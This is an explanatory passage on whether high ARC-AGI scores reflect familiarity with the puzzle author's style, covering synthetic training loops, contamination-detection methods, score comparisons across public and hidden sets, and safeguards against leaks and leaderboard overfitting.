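A developer with much more computing power can have a model produce both the puzzles and the reasoning that solves them. *ARC-AGI-3* outlines such a loop, which could work as follows:

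1. The model writes a puzzle, for example as a short program that draws random inputs and applies a rule to them.
2. The model then sees only the finished pairs and a test input, and tries to solve the puzzle, writing out its reasoning.
3. A checking program compares the answer with the correct grid, cell by cell.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the loop starts again with the improved model.

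This supplies the written reasoning that the web lacks. The model can learn which ideas to try first, how to test them against the pairs, and when to give up on one. No person has to write or grade anything, because the checking is automatic. According to the paper, the loop can scale to millions of tasks, enough to greatly reduce or even remove the need to adapt to a new puzzle during the test.

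The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have learned ARC-AGI-1 and 2 in this way, "either incidentally or intentionally". It could happen incidentally if a developer generated many kinds of checkable puzzles to improve general reasoning and some were coloured grids. The paper's evidence, Gemini 3's knowledge of ARC's colour code, does not show that Google ran the loop.

Contest teams have published smaller versions of this loop. SOAR, which won second prize for papers in 2025, trains a language model on its own attempts to write programs that solve the puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh trained Qwen3.8-27B on 1,036 of its own solutions whose final grids were correct. Its semi-private score under contest limits rose from 26.8% to 44.0%, but most of the gain came from changes in how they ran the model. ARC Prize had measured the original model at 42.4% without the time limit. Training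 on about a thousand solutions therefore made little visible difference, but this is weak evidence about a loop that produces millions.

### How a million look-alikes can cover a style

Suppose an author builds every puzzle from three different rules out of a stock of 60, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. There are (60 × 59 × 58) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 34,220 possible combinations. A developer who works out the 60 rules from the public puzzles and generates a million look-alikes will cover each combination about 29 times on average. A model trained on these look-alikes will have seen almost every combination the hidden puzzles could contain, even if those puzzles stay secret.

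Coverage falls quickly as the author combines more rules. The last column shows how many combinations the developer's program would miss if it chose them at random.

| Rules per puzzle | Possible combinations | Look-alikes per combination | Combinations never covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34,220 | 29 | almost none |
| 4 | 487,635 | 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 5,461,512 | 0.2 | 83% |

ARC-AGI-2 puzzles often apply several rules in sequence, which may be one reason the same systems scored lower on them than on the first version's puzzles. But a developer can generate more puzzles, and a model that has practised each rule in many combinations may not need to see every combination.

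If the author has 66 rules and the public puzzles reveal only 60, the model gets no practice with the other six, however many look-alikes the developer generates. About a quarter of the 45,760 possible combinations of three rules include at least one of those six, and to solve these puzzles the model has to discover the rules it hasn't practised. So the number of look-alikes matters less than whether the hidden puzzles use the same rules as the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly says that the loop of generating puzzles and training on them works if the public and private sets are too similar, for instance if both come from the same distribution.

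Real authors don't choose from a numbered list, and a model that has seen a combination 29 times may still fail to recognise it.

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

Contest entries run on the private tasks under tight compute limits, while ARC Prize tests companies' models on the semi-private tasks. The two kinds of score in this table are therefore only roughly comparable.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
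|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% | – |
| November 2024 | Contest winner (the ARChitects) | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 preview | about 75% | under 5% |
| November 2025 | Contest winner (NVARC) | – | 24.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner (Fields Model) | – | 91.25% |

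Opus 4.5's score was the best that ARC Prize (2025) reported for a commercial model in its review of that year. The leading companies' best scores on ARC-AGI-2 therefore rose from under 40% to almost 90% in about six months. Familiarity with the benchmark would have been easiest to gain during this period, but the same models also improved greatly at mathematics and programming, so better general reasoning could explain much of the rise.

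The contest winners of 2024 and 2025 used similar methods. The ARChitects, who won in 2024, started from a language model with eight billion parameters, trained it on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them, and then trained it again on each hidden task's demonstrations, a step called test-time training. NVARC, which won in 2025, built on their system and added its large collection of look-alike puzzles. The ARChitects came second that year with 16.53%, using a new kind of model that repeatedly refines a whole grid. MindsAI came third with 12.64% and also used test-time training. Nguyen and Trinh say the highest-scoring systems of both years trained on generated tasks.

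In the results of 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but does not say what Chen's system or the other three that passed 85% had trained on. All the winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can examine what they trained on.

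Better open models probably account for part of the jump. Nguyen and Trinh's best score, 56.67% on the semi-private tasks, came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open reasoning model that they shrank to fit the contest's computers. They chose which parts to keep partly by recording which ones the model used on public ARC tasks. Because the developer of such a model chose its original training data, a contest team can publish all of its own data and still not know how many ARC-like puzzles its system was trained on.

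### How far can a system get without other puzzles?

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a neural network with only 76,000 parameters. For each task, a fresh copy starts with random parameters and trains on that task's grids alone, for about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. It uses no pretraining, no dataset of other puzzles and no search through possible programs.

The network looks for the shortest description of the puzzle. If every output repeats a small pattern across the grid, for example, it is shorter to give the pattern once and say to repeat it than to list every cell. The short description also determines the missing output, so a network that compresses the known grids well can often fill in the unknown one. Chollet and colleagues report scores of 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, with the lower figure for the evaluation tasks, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

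At least a fifth of the first version's evaluation tasks can therefore be solved without experience of other puzzles. But Liao and Gu built some useful assumptions into the network, such as treating symmetrical versions of a grid alike, and they could study the public tasks while designing it. CompressARC's success is thus partly due to their knowledge, which Chollet's developer-aware definition of generalization takes into account.

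The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, does better with seven million parameters, scoring 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It proposes an answer and then improves it in up to 16 steps. Chollet and colleagues group it with CompressARC as a method that needs no pretraining and learns from one task's examples alone, but TRM learns from more than one task. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure for models of this type, in which one network trains on the demonstration pairs of many tasks, including those in the test. Only the answers to the test inputs stay hidden. The network learns a separate code for each task and uses it to select which task's rule to apply. TRM has trained on hundreds of Chollet's puzzles, though not on any text from the web.

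Others have had similar results with networks that start from random weights. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model for an hour and a half on public tasks, including the demonstrations of the test tasks. Hu, Cy and colleagues treated the grids as images in *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026). They trained a vision model only on ARC data, then used test-time training.

| System | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
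|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | The task itself | 20–34% | 4% |
| Vakde's model | Public ARC tasks | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | Public ARC tasks | 45% | 8% |
| Hu and colleagues' model | ARC data | 60.4% | – |
| NVARC | General text, ARC tasks and 103,000 look-alikes | – | 24% |

On ARC-AGI-1, the systems that learned from other ARC puzzles did much better than CompressARC. We would expect this if the puzzles share many parts, and Vakde says that every concept in the evaluation set also appears in the training set. But the networks also differ in size and design, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the extra puzzles. A fair test would train the same network with and without them.

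On ARC-AGI-2, these small networks scored only a few points higher than CompressARC when trained on public tasks alone. Faisal reports that by December 2026, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69%. A model can therefore solve about a third of the semi-private tasks without pretraining on web text. But a model trained from scratch may still have been trained on look-alike puzzles, and Faisal does not say whether this one was.

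*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes another system, AlexNot, which uses no neural networks. It searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstration pairs, guided by hand-written detectors based on Core Knowledge. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, more than three times CompressARC's result, and took about 30 seconds of CPU time per task. The detectors are prior knowledge supplied by people, much like the library of operations that the 2020 winner used.

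The 4% and 13% are minimums for what a system can do without training on other puzzles, and better methods could raise them a lot. Untrained people solved all the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so no task requires familiarity with Chollet's style, though some models may rely on it.

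## How can one tell whether a high score comes from knowing the style?

A company could find out how much practice on similar puzzles raised its model's score by training a second copy without those puzzles and comparing their scores. Outsiders usually have only the model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning. They have devised several tests using these, but most detect something narrower than knowledge of an author's style, such as memory of particular puzzles.

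### Colour names in the reasoning

Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of ARC-AGI's colour names is good evidence of exposure because the model saw only digits, and the match between digits and colours is arbitrary. If the model had known the ten colours but guessed which digit stood for which, it would have got both 3 and 6 right one time in 90. It probably didn't take the names from a more common code either. In the usual code for coloured text on computer terminals, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan, but the model correctly used green and magenta.

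The model almost certainly learned the code from material about ARC-AGI, but that material could have been puzzles, a program that displays them, or a forum post explaining the colours. A model that had read one such post could write the same sentence as a model that had practised on a million puzzles, so Chollet and colleagues cannot tell from the sentence how many points the exposure added to the model's score.

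A model that never mentions colours could still have been trained heavily on similar puzzles. Contest teams recolour their training puzzles at random, so this training would not teach a model to connect 3 with green.

### Asking for the rule

A model can also produce the right grid using a rule the puzzle's author did not intend. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens by asking three models for both the output grid and the rule behind it. They used ConceptARC, a 2023 collection of simple ARC-style puzzles with 480 test grids, covering 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They then sorted the rules by hand into those the puzzle's designers intended, those that fit the demonstrations but were not intended, and those that did not fit.

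In one puzzle, where digits stand for colours, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the digits that occur least often and return the second smallest. This rule fits the demonstrations and gives the right answer, but it depends on which digit stands for which colour, so it could fail if the same puzzle had different colours.

The table covers the models' attempts with digits as input and programming tools available. The last four columns divide up the correct grids only.

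| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The figure for people is probably a little low because almost a fifth of their rules were unclear or missing; excluding those, it is about 9%.

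Part of the difference may come from what each group saw. People worked with coloured pictures, where nobody would think to sort colours by number. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they worked with digits, but nobody has tested this.

A stated rule may also differ from what the model did. In over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked, the output grid followed from the stated rule, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the model used the rule to produce the grid. Each model also attempted 48 of the test grids three times, and its rule fell into the same category every time for only 54% to 56% of them, although the overall rates hardly changed.

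This method is good at finding shortcuts, but familiarity with an author's style could make a model look better on it. A model that knows an author's favourite rules should be more likely to state the one the author intended. o3 stated the intended rule for 73% of its correct grids, and some of those may reflect recognition rather than discovery. An odd rule about sorting digits, if anything, suggests that the model did not recognise the puzzle.

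Another way to look for shortcuts is to test the same rule on more inputs. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles about ConceptARC's 16 concepts, partly because recent models may have trained on the original puzzles. Each new puzzle has ten test inputs. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

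Those two figures would be the same if a model always either found the rule and applied it perfectly or failed completely. A shortcut that works for some inputs could explain the difference, but so could mistakes in drawing the grids. The models were open models, which outside researchers can run themselves, and are much weaker than the best commercial models of late 2026.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models had similar internal representations for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring, removal or movement, even when the puzzles' rules and concepts differed. This doesn't show where the models' knowledge came from. One would expect it from a model that had learned an author's stock of operations, but a model that worked out each rule from scratch would also have to represent what the rule does.

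### Changing the symbols

The digits in an ARC-AGI grid are only labels, so replacing them should make no difference to someone who understands the puzzle. Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the public evaluation tasks with each digit replaced by a symbol, for example 0 by an exclamation mark and 3 by an at sign. They ran both the original and the symbol version twice.

| Benchmark | With digits | With symbols |
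|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The model lost an average of about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 on ARC-AGI-2, a third of its ARC-AGI-2 score. Beger and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-5.2 have overfitted to the digits by training on ARC tasks.

That is plausible, but GPT-5.2 was trained on far more grids of digits than grids of punctuation, through ordinary programming and mathematics. Language models also process text in chunks called tokens, and a row of punctuation marks may divide into tokens less regularly than a row of digits. Either difference could lower the score of a model that had never been trained on ARC-AGI. As a control, researchers could make the same replacement in grid problems that look nothing like ARC-AGI and check whether the score falls as much. They could also swap the digits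 with one another, for example turning 3 into 8, which would break ARC's colour code but leave the text looking normal.

The loss also can't measure all of a model's familiarity with ARC-AGI. A model trained on thousands of Chollet's rules may take longer to read a grid that contains at signs, but it can then try the same rules in the same order. Familiar rules could therefore have contributed a lot to the 65% that GPT-5.2 kept on ARC-AGI-1.

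Larger changes of format also test other abilities. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the ConceptARC puzzles as images without tools, its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 5.6%. Much of this drop came from difficulty reading the images, since models often got even the size of the grid wrong. With tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the images but drew the right grid for only 29%. Such a drop is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's success with digits came from practice.

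### Changing the puzzle slightly

A stricter test is to change the puzzle so that the old answer becomes wrong. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to knights and knaves logic puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie.

Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Ann is a knave, her statement is false, so Bob is a knight. But then Bob's statement is true, which makes Ann a knight, a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. Suppose Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave". If Bob were a knave, his statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Bob is a knight and Ann is a knave. The reasoning is much the same, but the answer is reversed, so a model that repeats the answer it remembers from the first puzzle will get the second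 one wrong.

Xie and colleagues trained two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on up to 1,000 of these puzzles at a time. They then calculated a memorization score:

**memorization score = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after a small change) / all puzzles**

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 40 of those remain correct after the change, its score is (90 − 40) / 100, or 0.5. The models scored about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Rephrasing a puzzle did less harm than changing its logic, so the models depended much less on the exact wording.

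But the models also got better at puzzles they had not trained on, and training on puzzles with one number of people usually helped with other numbers. During training, Llama's memorization score rose, even though it failed changed versions of a smaller share of the training puzzles it solved. This can happen because the model solves more puzzles in total. For example, it might first solve 40 out of 100 and fail 30 of those after a change, and later solve all 100 and fail 50. It has then memorized 50 puzzles instead of 30, but it also solves 50 changed ones instead of 10. So a high memorization score doesn't mean a model cannot reason.

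When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, however, the trained models got almost everything wrong. They suggest that the models ignored the new definition because knights are usually honest. If so, the errors came from a habit, which is closer to dependence on a style than to memory of any one puzzle.

These were small models from 2024. Without special training, the best ordinary models at the time solved 11% of the puzzles with eight people, while OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved 86%. A current reasoning model would have less need for memorized answers.

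The same method would work on ARC-AGI's public tasks. In the task where a red shape moves until it touches a blue one, a researcher could redraw the demonstrations so that the red shape stops one cell short. If a model still makes the shapes touch, it is probably relying on memory or habit. A correct answer could come from reasoning, or from practice on other puzzles where shapes stop one cell short.

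### Having new authors imitate the old ones

Remembering particular problems also doesn't help a model with new problems of the same kind. In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a secret imitation called GSM1k. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one that took that many. Other people solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. They also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 problems.

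Several checks tested how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen people looked at sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick out the new one. They were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data were too old to include GSM8K, each did about equally well on both benchmarks.

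Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had memorized some of those problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could reason to some extent. Microsoft's small Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

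A model that knows GSM8K's style thoroughly can score just as high on GSM1k, because GSM1k was deliberately written in the same style. Suppose a model would solve 65% of problems of this difficulty in an unfamiliar style, familiarity with the style adds 15 points, and memory of particular GSM8K problems adds another 8. The model would then score 88% on GSM8K and 80% on GSM1k. The 8-point gap shows the effect of memory but not the effect of familiarity with the style, which raises both scores equally.

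Measuring the 15 points would take a third set of problems, with the same arithmetic but by writers who had never seen GSM8K. It would be hard to make these problems exactly as difficult as the existing ones, and if the model did worse on them, they might just be harder. Even if people solved both sets equally well, they might find them hard for different reasons. Models that have not trained on either set would be a useful check, as GPT-2 was for GSM1k, but few capable models today have avoided GSM8K. By mid-2024, GSM8K was already of little use for comparing leading models, whose reported scores were above 95%.

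### Comparing public and hidden scores

ARC-AGI allows a comparison like the one GSM1k provides, because Chollet wrote hidden puzzles as well as public ones. If a system does much better on the public puzzles than on the hidden ones, it may have memorized some of the public ones, or its developers may have adjusted it to them. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported these scores on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024.

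| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's system | 42% | 43% |
| 2020 contest winner | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

The 2020 winner had the largest gap, although it had not trained on anything from the web. Its hand-written operations may have suited the public puzzles better. Greenblatt's system had no gap, even though it used GPT-4o to write and refine programs, and GPT-4o's training data might well have included the public solutions.

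ARC Prize offered four possible explanations for the pattern: contamination, systems that overfit the public examples, small samples and unequal difficulty. The semi-private set had 100 tasks, so chance would typically move a score of 17% by about four points. That is too little to explain the 2020 winner's 22-point gap, but it could account for much of Claude's seven-point gap.

A system's scores on the public and semi-private tasks can differ because one set is easier. ARC Prize's current testing policy states that the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 are easier than the semi-private ones, so even a system that had seen none of them should do better on the public set. In ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder. The two sets are closely matched only in ARC-AGI-2, after trials with people. The policy has a different standard for each version when it checks whether a submitted system's two scores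 agree.

| Version | Which set is easier? | Largest difference that counts as good agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About equal | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 points |

Three points is a demanding standard because each ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set has only 120 tasks. If the two sets were drawn at random from one pool, a system that can solve half the tasks in that pool would get scores more than three points apart over half the time by chance. Carefully matching the sets makes such gaps less likely, and chance matters less for systems that solve nearly every task. Still, for a system that scores around 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a five-point gap would be weak evidence of overfitting.

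The AI start-up Poetiq raised the problem of gaps between public and semi-private scores in late 2025, when it announced high scores on the public sets. Poetiq builds a harness, software that guides other companies' models through repeated attempts and checks. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq noted that many of the underlying models did much worse on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones, and it expected its own system to lose points on ARC-AGI-1 for the same reason. It expected a smaller drop on ARC-AGI-2, whose sets are better matched. Poetiq also said that it had not trained its system on ARC-AGI-2 tasks but that the underlying models might have been trained on them.

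ARC Prize later tested a version of Poetiq's harness with Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues report that the score rose from 31% for the model alone to 54% with the harness, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. The harness did not change what Gemini had learned in training, so the extra 23 points came from trying, checking and revising. But this process could work better when the rules are familiar, because a model that has already learned the right idea is more likely to reach it after several attempts. Chollet and colleagues say that a harness still needs a model that knows enough about the kind of task.

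A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. A system might do equally well on both sets because it reasons well or because it knows the style they share. ARC Prize also watches for a gap that narrows over the years, which could mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked or that developers have overfitted to them.

### Searching the training data

All of these methods infer what a model has learned from its behavior. Searching its training data is more direct, but an ordinary search for copied text misses reworded problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these reworded problems, which they call semantic duplicates. A training example is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, even if the two share hardly any wording.

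Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish what it was trained on. They used a program to find the training examples closest in meaning to each test problem, then used another language model to check whether these were true duplicates. The search covered all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% of the pretraining data. It still found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming contests. The filters that AI companies use to remove test problems would have caught few of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

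Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raised the score, so Spiesberger and colleagues also ran training experiments. They divided each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on one half, paraphrased in several ways, and tested it on the other half. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether it had learned something more general. The benchmarks included MuSR, which consists of stories that require several steps of reasoning, such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic, which consists of logic puzzles.

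| Benchmark | Score before training | Score on the unseen half after training | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3%, then 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1%, then 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 53.6% | 55.3%, then 67.0% |

The MuSR result comes closest to measuring the value of knowing a style. Training on some of the benchmark's problems raised the model's score by about 20 points on others that it had not seen in any form. Training on non-duplicate texts about similar topics made almost no difference. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because the gain extends to new problems in the benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

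The evidence that the gain was shallow is weaker. The benchmark related to MuSR is a set of detective puzzles, and Olmo 3 scored only a little above chance on it, so the puzzles may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement. The gain on MBPP did carry over to the related benchmark, and there was no gain on ZebraLogic to carry over. The model also learned from reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 had written for each MuSR problem, and a better teacher produced larger gains. Some of the 20 points may therefore come from learning how to reason about such stories, which is more useful than learning one benchmark's patterns.

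A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four paraphrases of each of 125 problems. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on another 125 problems, which they had not seen, than models trained only on ordinary examples. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the comparison model got worse during training. The rate for each problem was realistic, but 5% of the training examples came from a single benchmark, which is a large share.

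Nobody outside the leading companies can search the training data of the models with the highest ARC-AGI scores for puzzles like the hidden ones, because the companies do not publish that data. ARC Prize would also have to let someone compare the data with its hidden puzzles. A third party trusted by both sides could do this, and the search could be more exact than one for paraphrased text. The third party could write each hidden puzzle's rule as a program and run it on the inputs of the training puzzles. If the program produced the right outputs for a training puzzle, that puzzle would have the same rule, whatever its colours and shapes.

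Such a search would still miss puzzles that share only some of a hidden puzzle's operations, and practicing on them may be the main benefit of knowing Chollet's style. A company could measure that benefit by repeating Spiesberger and colleagues' second experiment at a larger scale, with ARC-like puzzles instead of the paraphrases.

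## What does keeping puzzles hidden protect against?

Outsiders cannot check whether the leading companies trained their models on puzzles like the hidden ones, but the organisers can try to keep the hidden puzzles themselves out of the training data. How well this works depends on who has to see the puzzles during a test and how often the organisers report scores.

### Who sees which puzzles

Anyone can download ARC-AGI's public tasks, so a high score on them may come from remembered answers. ARC Prize tests companies' models on the semi-private tasks. Most of these models run on the companies' own computers, so ARC Prize has to send them the puzzles over the internet. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private tasks, which are used to score the annual contest. Contestants submit a program that runs on a machine without internet access, so they never see the puzzles.

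A developer can also tune a system to puzzles it has never seen, by making changes and keeping those that raise the score.

| Set | Who sees the puzzles | Remembered answers | Tuning to the scores | Leaks through a company's servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Possible | Possible | Irrelevant, since the puzzles are public |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize and the servers of the companies it tests | Blocked unless the puzzles leak | Possible with enough scores | Possible |
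| Private | A few trusted parties | Blocked | Possible if the contest keeps reporting scores on it | Blocked |

To limit tuning, ARC Prize tells companies that its evaluations are not a development tool. It chooses which models to test and doesn't average over repeated runs, though it often tests a model at several levels of reasoning effort. It also requires commercial providers to have more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that a company with that many customers is under pressure to build models that work generally. This seems like a weak safeguard because such a company also gains a lot from a high score. AI companies are among ARC Prize's donors, but its policy gives sponsors no access to the hidden puzzles.

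### Puzzles on a company's servers

When ARC Prize tests a model, it sends the demonstration pairs and the test input but withholds the answer. Withholding the answer was a useful precaution when models solved few of the puzzles. Now that the best models solve over 90% of ARC-AGI-2, a company that saved the puzzles could get most of the answers from its own model.

ARC Prize therefore requires every provider to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, a promise not to keep the puzzles after the test. It doesn't let models search the web, because a search could leak a puzzle. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, so that the most informative scores come from fresh tasks. ARC Prize still accepts that some leakage is possible over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private. It can remove a company's results or ban the company from testing for breaking the rules,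 but only if it detects the violation.

Hidden tasks become more exposed with each test that uses them. Between 9 June and 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed 38 entries from 14 developers, all with ARC-AGI-2 scores from tests on the same hidden tasks.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a requirement that the company retain data from the model's use. According to the newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under this requirement because they would have exposed its hidden puzzles. It said it would post results if it could test the model without handing the puzzles over.

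ARC Prize later published results for Fable 5 but did not explain what had changed. It dates the entry 9 June, which is probably when the model was released rather than when it was tested. If ARC Prize followed its own policy, Anthropic must have agreed not to keep the puzzles. The two organisations had evidently agreed on terms for at least one model by 24 July, when ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

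A company that stores puzzles does not necessarily train on them, and it may keep prompts only to look for misuse. But once it has stored the puzzles, ARC Prize has to trust every later decision about how the company uses its data. ARC Prize at first refused to rely on that trust, even though this meant giving up a timely result for one of the year's most important models.

There is some evidence that leaks don't explain the high scores of 2026. The contest winner scored 91.25%, close to the best semi-private scores, on the private tasks, which never go to a company's servers. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions can run offline. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, whereas models that had learned a leaked answer key would probably get everything right. These models could still have trained on leaked questions with answers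 from another model.

### The luck of the best entry

A contest can give away information about its puzzles without revealing any of them, because every score depends partly on which puzzles are in the set. Suppose each of 1,000 entries would solve half of all puzzles of this kind. On a set of 120 tasks, chance spreads their scores around 50% with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 120), or about 4.6 points. The highest of 1,000 independent scores would be about 65% on average, which is 3.24 standard errors above 50%. The winner would then be about 15 points ahead of the typical entry, though it was no better than the others.

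| Equally good entries | Expected best score, 120 tasks | Expected best score, 480 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 57% | 54% |
| 100 | 61% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 59% |

Using four times as many tasks halves the gain from luck. Having ten times as many entries adds only a few points.

Real entries are not independent. Many contestants build on the same published code, so their entries tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks. If three quarters of the variation in scores were common to all the entries, the best of 1,000 would gain about 7 points from luck instead of 15.

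Scoring the winner again on a second hidden set removes this gain. The winner did well because the first set happened to contain puzzles it could solve, so its expected score on different puzzles is 50%. This works only if the organisers pick the winner before they see any scores from the second set. If they rescore ten equally good finalists on another 120 tasks and announce the highest result, luck again raises the expected winning score, this time to 57%.

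### What teams learn from repeated scores

The first version of ARC-AGI had only one private set for its contests, 100 tasks that had not changed since 2019. Four contests used these tasks for the scores that contestants saw while competing. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate that contestants had received on the order of 10,000 such scores. They call this a significant risk of overfitting, since each score could reveal a tiny amount about the hidden tasks.

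For example, a team might add an operation that counts the holes in a shape and see its score rise from 40 to 42. The team then has reason to think that about two of the hidden tasks involve counting holes. If another operation doesn't change the score, the team drops it. After dozens of such trials, the program suits the 100 hidden tasks better than it would suit 100 others by the same author, even though nobody on the team has seen the hidden ones.

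Chollet and colleagues do not estimate how many points contestants gained this way. Luck alone could have decided some of the places in 2024. The entries in second to fifth place scored 40%, 40%, 37% and 37%, so only three tasks separated second place from fifth.

A determined contestant can extract much more from a test of yes-or-no questions. Suppose someone submits 100 random answer sheets to a 100-question test without reading the questions. A typical sheet scores about four points above or below 50%. The contestant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which makes all the sheets slightly better than chance, and then takes a majority vote of the sheets on each question. The combined sheet would score almost 80% on this test, but only about 50% on a new one. This attack wouldn't work directly on ARC-AGI, where random grids are practically never right, but a team could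 combine variants of a real solver in a similar way.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence in *The Ladder* (2015). Their leaderboard shows a new score, rounded, only if it beats the previous best by more than a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the margin is five points and a team's best score so far is 40. If its next entries score 42, 37 and 44, the leaderboard shows 40 each time, and the team can't tell which changes helped. An entry that scores 46 appears as 45. The random answer sheets would then be nearly useless, because the contestant couldn't tell most of the good ones from the bad ones.

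Blum and Hardt also proved a limit on how far the Ladder's displayed best score can be from the true score. On an ordinary leaderboard, the gain from an attack can grow with the square root of the number of entries, so 100 times as many entries can produce ten times the gain. With the Ladder and a set of 100 questions, going from 100 to 10,000 entries raises the limit by only about 15%. But the limit is too loose to be very useful for such a small set. The Ladder also withholds feedback from honest teams when their real improvements are smaller than the margin, as they often are.

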